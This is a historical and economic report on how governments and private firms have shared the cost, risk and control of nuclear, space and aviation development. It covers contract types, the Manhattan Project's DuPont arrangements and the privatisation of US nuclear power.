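# Government-led programmes in nuclear, space and aviation technology, and their relations with private developers

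## How can a state work with private firms to develop a new technology?

A government-led programme is one in which the state sets the goal, provides most of the early money and makes the main development decisions, whoever does the work. The best-known examples are two American programmes, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Private companies did much of the building in both. No government ran aviation as a single project, but governments bought aircraft, paid for research and wrote the safety rules. The long histories of nuclear, space and aviation technology show how states and private developers divide the cost, risk and control of something new. These histories are newly relevant because of artificial intelligence (AI), which relied on public money for decades and whose leading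 work, as Haddad notes in *Funding the future* (2026), now happens in private laboratories.

### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology has many uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are the standard examples. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, counted aircraft, nuclear power, the space industries, computers, semiconductors and the internet as general-purpose technologies, and argued that American military research and purchases had played an important part in advancing all six.

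*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, sets a stricter test for a general purpose technology. The technology must start out crude and grow more complex, develop together with a cluster of supporting technologies, make many later inventions possible, change economic and often social structures, have a wide range of applications, and have no close substitute. Aircraft meet this test fairly well, since nothing else carries people across an ocean in a few hours. Space technology is harder to classify, because satellites serve navigation, weather forecasting and communications, but many industries use them only indirectly. Nuclear power looks weakest, because its main civilian product is electricity, which coal and gas plants also make, and by Ruttan's own account its expansion in the United States had halted by the end of the 1970s.

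Bekar and colleagues accept that the boundary is a matter of degree. They also report that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: the steam engine, electrification and, with more dispute, information technology. That list excludes nuclear, space and aviation technology.

### Why private firms may spend too little

The economic case for public support starts from the claim that firms, left to themselves, invest less in invention than would be best for society. The classic version, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), treats invention as the production of information, which costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. Suppose a firm discovers that some metal withstands great heat. Every manufacturer that uses the metal for this purpose gains, and so does a rival that then tests related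 metals, but the discoverer can charge only a few of them. Economists use the term spillovers for benefits that reach people or firms who did not pay for the work.

A strong patent would help the discoverer but create a different loss, because the price would exclude people who could have used the knowledge at almost no extra cost. The problem is worst for basic research, because its only output is an input to other research.

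The other half of the argument is that a firm cannot easily insure itself against the risk of a failed invention, because the insurer cannot tell bad luck from lack of effort, and full cover would weaken the firm's effort. A large company can spread its risk over many small projects, but this works badly when the project is a reactor or a rocket. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, showed this arithmetically. Let σ² be the variance of the result of one project, a measure of how widely it may differ from what the firm expects. Two independent projects of that size have a combined variance of 2σ². One programme that costs as much as both, but whose parts go well or badly together, has twice that variance, 4σ². In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, the economist C. J. Hitch put the cost of developing a new military aircraft or missile at $0.5 billion to $2 billion,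 more than any aircraft company could risk.

Long development times make the problem worse. Ruttan found that most general-purpose technologies needed several decades of support before they were commercially viable, while private managers can rarely wait even ten years for a return. Jenn Gustetic, who spent over 13 years at the US space agency NASA, told Haddad that private investors will take risks on a product or a business model but are much less willing to pay to find out whether a technology works at all.

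Weapons and Moon rockets pose a further difficulty because they have a single buyer. A firm that builds a special plant for that buyer has nowhere else to sell if the buyer cancels or bargains the price down, so it wants a commitment before it starts. In Williamson's figures for 1954–1963, the yearly sales of twelve leading aerospace firms deviated from their trend by 18% of the average level, compared with 7% to 10.5% for large firms in chemicals, electrical equipment, steel and aluminium. Dependence on government orders may help to explain the difference.

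None of this proves that a government will do better. The firmest guide Arrow could suggest for how much a state should spend was the returns on its past spending, and he cited Hitch's view that governments avoid risky inventions and centralise too much. There are also historical exceptions, such as electric power, which by Ruttan's own account began entirely in the private sector. Ruttan nonetheless held that private firms cannot be relied on to develop new general-purpose technologies without substantial public support. A *Review article* on the book behind Ruttan's paper judged the research too casual to support its conclusions. AI is an awkward case for both sides because private companies now lead it, but they took it up after public agencies had funded its early decades.

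### What the state can do

A government that decides to act can take several roles, often at the same time.

- Owner: the state holds the plant and may hire a company or university to run it, which makes it a government-owned, contractor-operated plant. The wartime works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, were of this kind.
- Customer: the state buys the product (the general word for government buying is procurement). An Air Force order for a jet tanker solved Boeing's problem of how to finance what became the 707 airliner, according to Ruttan.
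- Funder of research: by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.
- Provider of shared facilities: engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, tested and improved the American aircraft that fought in the Second World War.
- Regulator: from 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission regulated nuclear technology while also promoting it, a combination known as a dual mandate.
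- Insurer: in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 the United States promised to cover damages from a reactor accident beyond what private insurance would pay, up to a limit. Such a promise is an indemnity.

### Who pays when the work costs more than planned

Most of these roles involve a contract, and much of the bargaining over it concerns cost overruns. For example, a project that both sides expect to cost 100 may end up costing 150.

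A cost-plus contract repays the firm's allowable costs and adds a fee. If those costs rise from an expected 100 to 150 and the fee is fixed at 7, the state pays 157. US law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of cost, because the firm would then profit from its own overrun. In this example, a 7% fee would grow from 7 to 10.5.

Under a fixed-price contract, the state pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. For example, the price might be 120 for work planned to cost 100. If the work costs 100, the firm makes 20, which is its reward for carrying the risk. If it costs 150, the state still pays 120 and the firm loses 30.

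An incentive contract splits the difference between planned and actual cost. The two sides agree on a target cost *T*, a target fee *F* and the share *s* of any overrun that the firm will bear. If the actual cost is *C*, then

state's payment = *C* + *F* − *s*(*C* − *T*).

Suppose the target cost is 100, the fee is 7 and the firm's share of any overrun is 20%. If the work costs 150, the state pays 150 + 7 − 10 = 147, and the firm loses 3 instead of earning 7. Actual contracts limit this formula. Under Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the US federal purchasing rules, the cost-plus version has a minimum fee and the fixed-price version has a price ceiling. In the example, a minimum fee of zero would raise the state's payment to 150, while a ceiling of 130 would reduce it to 130 and leave the firm with a loss of 20.

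Milestone payments are set sums that the state pays only when the firm completes an agreed step. Suppose a project is expected to cost 100 and the state offers five milestone payments of 10 each. If the firm quits after the third milestone, the state has paid 30 and has no finished product. Even if the firm completes all five, it receives only 50 from the state, so the arrangement suits a firm that hopes to sell to other customers as well.

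| Contract | State pays | Firm's result | Firm's gain from saving 1 unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, fixed fee of 7 | 157 | gains 7 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 120 | 120 | loses 30 | 1 |
| Incentive, firm bears 20% | 147 | loses 3 | 0.2 |
| Five milestones of 10, firm quits after three | 30 | 30 less its own spending so far | 1 |

The last column explains much of how contractors behave. Under cost-plus with a fixed fee, a firm earns no more by cutting costs. Williamson argued that it even gains by spending freely, because the Pentagon awarded new contracts partly on a firm's stock of plant and skilled people, and the current contract would pay for both. Contractors therefore hoarded engineers they did not yet need and did work in-house that specialist suppliers could have done more cheaply. Arrow was milder, pointing out that a firm with a record of waste might lose the next contract.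 Williamson's reply, in effect, was that nobody could judge that record, because a contractor can defend almost any overrun when the design keeps changing. Wasteful firms were therefore seldom penalised.

Cost-plus contracts still serve a purpose. Arrow described cost-plus as a fixed-price contract with an insurance policy attached. In the example, the firm would receive its price of 120, return 113 as the premium, and have the state cover the full cost of 150. The firm would keep 7, and the state would pay 157 in total. Because the state can bear a loss that would ruin a company, it can choose the firm that builds best rather than the richest one.

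A fixed price gives a contractor the strongest reason to save money, but also a reason to deliver the least that the contract's wording allows. Klee Dienes, a former Army helicopter pilot who now runs a defence software company, described to Haddad a radio-programming tool that opened on a blank screen with a menu of 17 numbered actions. Dienes attributed this design to a low bidder working through a list of 17 items in a statement of work.

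Boeing's KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force, is a larger test. Boeing won a fixed-price incentive contract in 2011 to develop it from an existing airliner, the 767. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) that the expected cost of the whole programme had fallen from $51.7 billion to $42.9 billion and that the contract had shielded the government from some cost increases. But the aircraft came nearly three years late with critical defects in the refuelling system, and the Air Force was withholding 20% of the price of each one. Boeing's losses reached roughly $8 billion by the end of 2025, according to Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026). Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the deal "a bad contract" and said that the company would reprice the next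 order, so the Air Force may lose some of its savings.

The KC-46 at least began from a known aircraft. When the design itself is unknown, a firm has no sound basis for setting a price. If several firms bid, the lowest bid is likely to come from the one that most underestimated the work. A bid high enough to be safe will probably lose. If it wins and the work goes smoothly, the large profit is also a problem, because the armed services, as Williamson noted, feared criticism from Congress whenever contractors earned a lot. Many firms would rather not bid. The Kiowa County Press reported that Chris Kubasik, the chief executive of the defence contractor L3Harris, told investors in 2023 that it was very hard to commit to a fixed price without knowing the specification, and that the company passed on some Pentagon contracts. Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, said the company had signed no fixed-price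 development contracts and did not intend to, according to Cheddar. Trimble and Everstine, in *Red Ink Tops $16 Billion On Risky USAF Fixed-Price Defense Deals*, put the losses on fixed-price deals with the Air Force at more than $16 billion.

Firms once took on the financial risk of development themselves. Before the Second World War, Hitch recalled, the Army Air Corps would announce a competition in general terms, and each company built one to three prototypes with its own money. The winner got a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. Rising development costs ended this practice, and by the early 1960s companies competed with drawings and estimates instead. This tempted them to promise too much, and the Air Force was then tied to one supplier on a cost-plus contract.

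American rules still allow cost-plus contracts for development work. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April, makes fixed prices the default and requires the head of an agency to approve large exceptions, above $100 million at the Pentagon and $35 million at NASA. This approval is not required for research or for pre-production development of major systems. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, officials may repay costs only where they cannot define the work or estimate its cost well enough to fix a price, and they should move to firmer pricing as experience builds up. Williamson wanted to go further and break large systems into separate components, so that less of the work would be so uncertain.

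The main programmes, in order of their starting dates:

- 1915–1958: NACA's aeronautical research in the United States
- from 1925: US air mail contracts with private airlines
- 1942–1946: the Manhattan Project
- 1946–1975: the US Atomic Energy Commission, with private ownership of reactors allowed from 1954
- 1961–1972: Apollo
- 1962–2003: Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner
- 1963–1971: the American supersonic airliner, which never flew
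- 1970–1983: the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which was never finished
- from 2006: NASA's purchases of cargo and later crew flights to the International Space Station

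## How did the US government get private companies to build the atomic bomb?

The US government set the goal of building the atomic bomb, paid for the work and carried almost all the risk. Companies and universities designed, built and ran most of the plants and laboratories under contract to the Army. The Army had to persuade DuPont, the chemical company that made the plutonium, to take the job.

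The project began under civilian scientists. From late 1941 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran the uranium research through a committee known as S-1, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the project. Bush and his colleague James Conant, a chemist, realised that the committee could not manage full-scale construction and turned to the Army, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved a report that proposed building production plants, and the Army's Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build them. General Leslie Groves took charge in September. The scientists kept a role in directing the project through Bush, who sat with an admiral and two generals, including Groves, on the Military Policy Committee, which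 had general charge of it.

### Who did what

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes out of ordinary uranium. In 1942 nobody knew which material the country could produce in time, so the Army hired different companies to try different methods.

One way to obtain uranium-235 was gaseous diffusion. A diffusion plant pumps a uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, and the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. Each pass raises the concentration of uranium-235 only slightly, so the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 3,000 stages. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg formed a unit called Kellex to design the plant, and the chemical company Union Carbide ran it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014).

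Electromagnetic separation used magnets to sort the atoms by weight. Staff from the physicist Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley started up each unit and handed it to Tennessee Eastman, part of the photographic company Eastman Kodak. Kenneth Nichols, who managed the District under Groves, told an interviewer for Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection, that the company's operators got more out of the machines than Lawrence's scientists did. The operators were mostly young women who on average had not finished eighth grade. When a needle moved, he said, they turned a knob as instructed, while the scientists began to wonder why it had moved.

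DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, in Washington state. It also built a small reactor at Oak Ridge for the University of Chicago to operate. Scientists designed the bomb itself at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment there, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* explains.

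Private initiative had even brought some of the uranium into the country. Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had shipped nearly 1,250 tonnes of rich ore from the Congo to New York because he feared that Germany would get it. He told the US government about it in the spring of 1942 and heard nothing back for months. Nichols bought all of it the day after Groves took command.

The Army chose the companies, supplied them and pushed them. Nichols recalled that he and his superiors identified the executive in each company whose orders nobody would contradict, and went to that person when work fell behind. They passed over the first company they visited about K-25's pumps because its managers seemed weak, and gave the job to the machinery maker Allis-Chalmers.

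### How DuPont came to accept

The Army first gave the whole construction job to one engineering firm, Stone and Webster. By October 1942 the work was too complicated and too scattered for a single company, and Groves wanted DuPont for the plutonium work. DuPont designed and built its own factories, and during the First World War it had put up an explosives plant in Tennessee along with a town for 30,000 workers.

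Early in October, DuPont agreed to help design a small chemical plant without learning what the plant was for. Groves made the full request on 31 October. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a US Department of Energy history, he told the company's officials that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. The officials hesitated because a nuclear chain reaction was far outside the company's experience and DuPont was already short of technical staff. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, later compared the task to perpetual motion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

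DuPont sent engineers to Chicago to review the research. On 10 November its executives told Groves that regular production might begin in 1945 if every assumption turned out favourably, but that the odds were poor. They also suggested that the government compare plutonium with the rival processes before committing to it, and three DuPont employees joined the five-member committee that made the comparison. Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December, one day before the Chicago scientists achieved the first chain reaction. DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December and worked under it for about nine months until the final version was ready.

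According to the museum, a telephone call from Roosevelt persuaded Carpenter. Smyth and OSTI do not mention a call. Both say that Groves told the company how important the President considered the work, and Smyth adds that DuPont accepted only because of such assurances.

DuPont's experience in the First World War did much to shape the terms of its contract. The company had made 40% of the smokeless powder that the Allies fired in that war, and critics afterwards called it and similar companies "merchants of death". To avoid further accusations, its leaders refused any profit or patents and said that they would leave the weapons business when the war ended. The contract was cost-plus, with a fixed fee of one dollar. Groves explained in a memoir, extracted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial painters of World War I*, that even the dollar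 was included only for legal reasons. The government also paid an allowance for DuPont's general expenses, and the company had to return whatever it did not spend.

DuPont had less reason to spend freely than the later defence contractors that Williamson described, because the government owned the plant and the company meant to leave. Even so, the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed in a joint memorandum of September 1943, *1943 Memorandum Construction*, that speed, assurance of production and safety mattered more than cost.

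The same memorandum shows why the company wanted protection. Scientists had so far made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day. If the cooling water stopped and the safety devices failed, water in the reactor would start to boil within three seconds, and the reactor might then burst and release radioactive smoke that could kill people nearby. The site therefore had to be at least 20 miles from any town of more than 1,000 people. DuPont would not risk its resources on hazards that nobody could measure, and the university would not guarantee its own process. The government accepted responsibility for both the success of the plant and any harm it did. Bush presented the arrangement to Roosevelt and recorded his approval in a March 1943 letter, now in the Hagley library's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*.

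DuPont also asked for copies of the documents that gave the Army power to sign such contracts, because investigators had gone after munitions makers before. Nichols found that the existing authority did not satisfy the company. The Army had been signing contracts for almost two years without checking its authority to do so, and in April 1944 the War Department delegated the necessary powers to Groves and backdated them to September 1942.

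DuPont took the job on the condition that it had complete control. Groves welcomed this because it spared the Army from coordinating a company and a university. The Chicago scientists still had to agree to each major technical decision, but DuPont's engineers did much to shape the design. They dropped the scientists' first choice, a reactor cooled by helium, and chose water cooling, which a group under the physicist Eugene Wigner had studied. The scientists also wanted each reactor to be different. DuPont asked Nichols whether the Army wanted plutonium or "to advance the art", and the Army ordered identical reactors.

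### Why it went so fast

Groves had to persuade DuPont to take part, but the Army did not have to persuade every supplier of valves and steel, because wartime laws let the government rank orders by urgency. The War Production Board, which was in charge of industrial production, required manufacturers to accept ranked orders and schedule them accordingly. According to the Manhattan District's official history (1947), the project's general rating was at first no higher than that of other war construction, to avoid attracting attention. But from 26 September 1942 the District could put the top rating, AAA, on any order that needed it. Where a rating was not enough, the Board could send a manufacturer written instructions on what to make and when, and the District obtained hundreds of these.

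The same priority gave the District first call on building workers across the country. Its recruiters sent those from east of the Mississippi to Oak Ridge and those from the west to Hanford. According to the District's history, the project could not have succeeded without its priority. The District was judging its own needs, but the claim is credible because other war programmes needed the same steel, copper and carpenters.

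A second reason for the speed was that the Army pursued several processes at once instead of waiting to find out which was best. The report that Roosevelt approved in June 1942 listed four. The Army dropped the centrifuge, built the other three and later added thermal diffusion. This was expensive, since K-25 alone cost $512 million to build, but a failure in one process would not have ended the project.

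The contractors also began building before the science was settled. K-25 was one-third complete before Kellex had a barrier that worked. A factory in Illinois was already producing an earlier type when Kellex found a better one, and Groves agreed to strip and refit the factory. At Hanford, DuPont designed reactors of 250,000 kilowatts, more than a million times the power at which the only reactor then working had run, 0.2 kilowatts. Smyth wrote that no engineer "in his right mind" would consider such a leap in peacetime. The small reactor at Oak Ridge was meant to give practice, but it came too late to guide Hanford's reactor design. Because of this haste, the plants shut down repeatedly and needed constant repairs when they started up, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short Energy Department history.

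According to that history, secrecy also helped the project. Few people knew enough to object, so Groves could choose sites and spend money with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House supported the project. By the end of the war, the project had cost about $2.2 billion. It employed 120,000 people in February 1945, according to Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945).

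### What secrecy cost

The Army hid the money in larger parts of the War Department's budget, under headings such as "Expediting Production". Nichols remembered that three members of each house of Congress knew the purpose, while Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number at eight. Other members heard rumours of waste but could not check them. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee examined war spending, planned to inspect the Hanford site, but the War Department refused. Nichols believed that Roosevelt had asked Truman to stop, while the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* attributes the request to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war.

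By February 1945 Albert Engel, a member of the House committee that approved the Army's budget, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson, who handled the money as under secretary of war, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Members of the committee held a secret hearing at Oak Ridge that spring. The project had already spent $1.2 billion by February, more than half of its eventual cost, so the hearing came too late to affect most of the spending. Nichols, who had benefited from the arrangement, thought that nobody could keep such a project secret in peacetime, or should be permitted to.

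Secrecy also slowed the work it protected. Under a policy called compartmentalisation, people learned only what their own task required. Even the final contract with DuPont left out the product, the site and the process, and a separate top-secret letter explained what its terms meant. The three parties to the 1943 memorandum agreed that extreme secrecy had harmed speed and quality and would continue to do so. Nichols thought it helped scientists, who by his estimate spent half their time in peacetime keeping up with their field and could now spend all of it on the job. Both may be right, since compartmentalisation could keep physicists focused on one task while preventing engineers from learning why a part had to be so precise.

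The policy had mixed results in protecting secrets. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed information to the Soviet Union. Manufacturing knowledge was harder to steal. When Nichols visited Britain's gaseous diffusion plant in 1949, its chief engineer was struggling with the seals, the barrier and the leaks, the same problems the Americans had started with. British physicists had toured the American plants during the war, but none of them could describe how to make the parts. The contractors' engineers had that knowledge, and in Nichols's experience they had little wish to publish it. The United States did not share it with Britain, its ally, so the British had to solve the same problems again.

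### The laboratories that outlived the war

The Manhattan District handed its work to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, at the end of 1946. DuPont had promised to stay at Hanford only until 31 October 1946, and it left despite a personal plea from Patterson, by then secretary of war. General Electric took over the plant. The basic arrangement stayed the same because the government still owned the site and could hire another contractor to run it.

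Congress kept this model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Furman's *Establishing the Legal Framework for the Interaction of Science, Government, and Industry* recounts that in 1949 President Truman personally asked the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and that AT&T did so without profit or fee.

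A year later the Commission asked DuPont to build new reactors for hydrogen bomb materials at Savannah River, South Carolina. The company again wanted full responsibility for the work and again took a fee of one dollar. It also asked for a letter from Truman confirming that national security required the work. TIME reported that the government was suing to break up DuPont at the same time, in three separate cases. DuPont had meant to leave the weapons business in 1946, but it ran Savannah River until 1989.

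The argument for keeping such contracts in peacetime is that they let the government use the management skills of companies and universities, according to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). Laboratory staff are not federal employees, and they can advise companies or join start-ups based on their laboratory's technology. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, by Jefferson Lab's count.

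## How did nuclear power pass from a state monopoly to private owners?

In the United States, private owners took over nuclear power in stages. A 1954 law let companies own reactors, a utility ordered the first large one without government aid in 1963, and a 1964 law let companies own the fuel. The federal government paid for much of the research that made this possible. Since 2025 it has again been helping private firms test and finance reactors.

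### The monopoly and the fight over ending it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed only Atomic Energy Commission facilities to make or possess fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction. Companies could not run their own reactors because they could not possess the fuel. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history of the industry written for the Energy Department, reports that all nuclear information was secret unless the Commission released it, and that nobody could patent a nuclear invention. Companies took part only as contractors, as General Electric did at Hanford.

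The Commission did little to develop nuclear electricity at first. Uranium was scarce, and nearly all of it went into weapons between 1946 and 1952, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a summary by Energy Department historians. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced the first small amounts of electricity in December 1951.

President Eisenhower wanted private industry to develop nuclear power because he thought companies would do it faster, although he doubted that they would take part without large subsidies. In March 1953 his National Security Council decided that the state would keep paying for long-term research and that the owners of power stations would carry the financial risk, as in any other industry.

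Congress had to change the law first, and the debate revived an old quarrel over whether the state or private companies should supply electricity. Republicans and industry wanted private ownership of reactors. Democrats feared that the new law would give private interests a technology that the public had paid for. Their suspicions grew when they learned of the Dixon–Yates contract, under which the Atomic Energy Commission would buy electricity from private utilities that planned a coal plant on the Mississippi, instead of from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Democrats thought the administration was using the Commission to weaken the Authority. After six months of argument and one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, Eisenhower signed the new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954.

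The Act let companies own and run reactors under a licence from the Commission, gave them access to secret data and allowed patents on civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel for the next ten years, so utilities had to lease the uranium for their reactors.

In 1956 the Democrats tried again with a bill by Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, which would have ordered the Commission to build six large nuclear power projects in different regions. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, suspected a plan for an "atomic TVA". The bill passed the Senate easily but failed in the House by twelve votes, so the United States came fairly close to building a large state-owned nuclear industry alongside the private one.

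### Shippingport

The first full-scale American nuclear power station began as a reactor for an aircraft carrier. The administration cancelled the carrier reactor as too expensive, but Westinghouse had already begun work on it at Bettis, a Commission laboratory in Pennsylvania. The Commission proposed to remove the naval features and use the rest of the design for a power station. It gave the project to Admiral Hyman Rickover because this was the quickest and surest way to get a plant built. His staff had successfully tested a submarine reactor in 1953.

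The design was a pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat out of the core without boiling and makes steam in a second circuit. In a boiling-water reactor, the other main type, the water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. Both are called light-water reactors because they use ordinary water.

Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, offered a site at Shippingport on the Ohio River. It also offered to supply the turbine and generator, run and maintain the station, and contribute to the cost of the reactor, which Westinghouse would design and the government would own. Duquesne would buy the steam from the Commission at rates that favoured the government. The Commission told Congress that the offer was almost too good. Some members of Congress had wondered why the government should build a full-scale plant that could not produce electricity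 at a competitive cost, and the offer quietened most of them.

Shippingport showed that a utility could work with a reactor, but nobody could repeat the arrangement across an industry. The government chose the design, managed construction and owned the most important part of the plant.

### The demonstration programme and its dilemma

The Commission responded with the Power Reactor Demonstration Program, which invited utilities and manufacturers to propose plants that they would build and own, with some government help. Holl and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "Shippingport dilemma". The Commission wanted to help because it doubted that companies would choose the right designs or accept the risks. But the more it paid, the more each plant would resemble Shippingport, a state project in which a company took part. If it paid less, the companies would really own their plants, but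 the Commission would lose its say over which reactors the country developed.

The first round showed how hard it was to find a middle course. Four groups applied, and none strictly followed the Commission's criteria. Two proposed government projects with industrial participation, the opposite of what the Commission had asked for. Two of the resulting plants, Dresden, near Chicago, and Hallam, in Nebraska, were at opposite extremes. Dresden's owners withdrew during negotiations and built their reactor with private money. At Hallam, the Commission changed the contract and ended up owning the reactor.

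The terms changed from round to round:

| Round | Opened | What the Commission offered | Plants built |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 1955 | Research, and fuel for seven years | Yankee Rowe (pressurised water), Dresden (boiling water, after leaving the programme), Hallam (sodium-cooled with graphite), Fermi (breeder) |
| Second | September 1955 | Payment for the reactor, which it then owned; the utility owned the rest | Elk River and La Crosse (boiling water), Piqua (cooled by an organic liquid) |
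| Third | January 1957 | Much the same as in the first round | Big Rock Point and Pathfinder (boiling water), San Onofre (pressurised water), Carolinas–Virginia (heavy water), Peach Bottom (gas-cooled) |
| Modified third | August 1962 | Research before construction, worth up to 10% of the plant's cost | Haddam Neck (pressurised water) |

The second round was for small reactors, under 40 megawatts, that might suit rural areas or foreign buyers. Its customers were public utilities and cooperatives with little money, which helps explain why the Commission went back to owning reactors. By the last round, the Commission was asking for large plants based on proven designs and expected the industry to pay nearly all the cost.

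Besides helping individual plants, the Commission spent $12.7 billion (in 2010 dollars) on research into civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972, according to Gillespie and colleagues. The Price–Anderson indemnity of 1957 was another incentive, and General Electric and Westinghouse were unwilling to sell reactors without it.

In late 1962, the Commission reported to President Kennedy that light-water reactors were close to competing with coal and needed no more government development programmes, apart from work on fuel and components. It also admitted that its efforts in the 1950s had produced an industry with too much capital and too little work. Fourteen companies had built or proposed reactors, but only four went on to sell commercial ones.

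### Fixed prices and the rush of orders

On 12 December 1963, Jersey Central Power and Light Company announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt boiling-water reactor from General Electric for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. General Electric would build the whole plant for a fixed price, adjusted only for inflation. People called such plants "turnkey" because the buyer had only to turn the key and open the door. Jersey Central expected the station to be cheaper than a conventional one within five years of start-up. In August 1964, Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear fuel.

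Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Gillespie and colleagues count 13 or 14 turnkey plants, depending on whether a contract with a capped price is included, and two of these also belonged to the demonstration programme. Holl and colleagues count nine. Both manufacturers took substantial losses on the turnkey plants and stopped offering such terms in mid-1966.

General Electric and Westinghouse were large enough to survive the overruns, and smaller rivals could not match their prices. By taking these losses, the two companies gained a lead that lasted for decades, and in 2016 their reactors still accounted for about 80% of American nuclear capacity. For a utility, the turnkey contract removed the biggest uncertainty, the cost of construction. It also misled every other utility about what a reactor cost, because the manufacturer was selling at a loss it would not accept again.

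Orders increased after the fixed prices ended, with utilities ordering 44 more plants on cost-plus terms in the next year and a half. Electricity demand was growing by about 7% a year, and nobody could yet check the estimates against the actual cost of a finished large plant. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969. By the time the first full-scale reactors of both types were running, orders had reached 70,000 megawatts.

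The new plants were also much bigger than any in service. In 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. The largest in operation produced 255 megawatts, according to Holl and colleagues.

DuPont had made a larger leap at Hanford, but it built identical reactors, and one company managed the work and kept the experience. In the rush to build commercial plants, 61 utilities came to own reactors, and few managed their own construction. About half had only one plant, so a utility that learned from an expensive mistake often had no second reactor where it could apply the lesson.

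### Why the costs rose

American reactors became more expensive as more were built, although engineers usually expect the cost of a new technology to fall. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the average real cost of a plant rose by 440% between those begun in 1966–1967 and those begun in 1974–1975. They also give an average increase of 14% a year, which would not quite triple the cost over eight years. Costs clearly rose, but the two figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

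Costs rose most for reactors finished after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. General Electric's reactors cost an average of about $1,400 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, if they were finished before the accident, and about $6,000 if they were finished afterwards. Westinghouse's average rose from about $1,500 to $4,100. Regulators required changes after the accident, including to plants still under construction. But the later plants were also bigger and had taken longer to build, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase the new rules caused.

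The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to separate some of these causes in a statistical analysis that Gillespie and colleagues reproduce. It attributed three quarters of the increase to the use of more labour, materials, equipment and land for each plant. The analysis also helps to explain why building larger reactors did not save money. If construction took equally long, a reactor of twice the size cost about a third less per kilowatt. But doubling the size lengthened construction by about two thirds, and a delay of that length raised the cost by about 85%. Taken together, the EIA's estimates imply that the cost per kilowatt changed by a factor of

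2^(−0.569 + 1.210 × 0.732) ≈ 1.25.

The first number in the exponent is the direct saving from size. The product is the effect of size on construction time multiplied by the effect of construction time on cost. By this calculation, the larger reactor cost about 25% more per kilowatt. The analysis left out at least 26 unfinished plants, some of which had the longest delays, so it may understate the problem.

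Growth in electricity use then slowed, from 7.4% a year before the oil embargo of 1973 to 2.9% a year after 1975. Utilities cancelled many of the plants they had on order and all nine that they ordered after 1975.

### Did the best reactor win?

Every commercial reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this was a case of lock-in, in which an early start matters more than quality. The Navy chose light water for submarines and paid for its early development, so the design had a long head start when a civilian market appeared. By the time other designs were ready, light water was entrenched, even though many engineers and economists thought it was not the best technology available.

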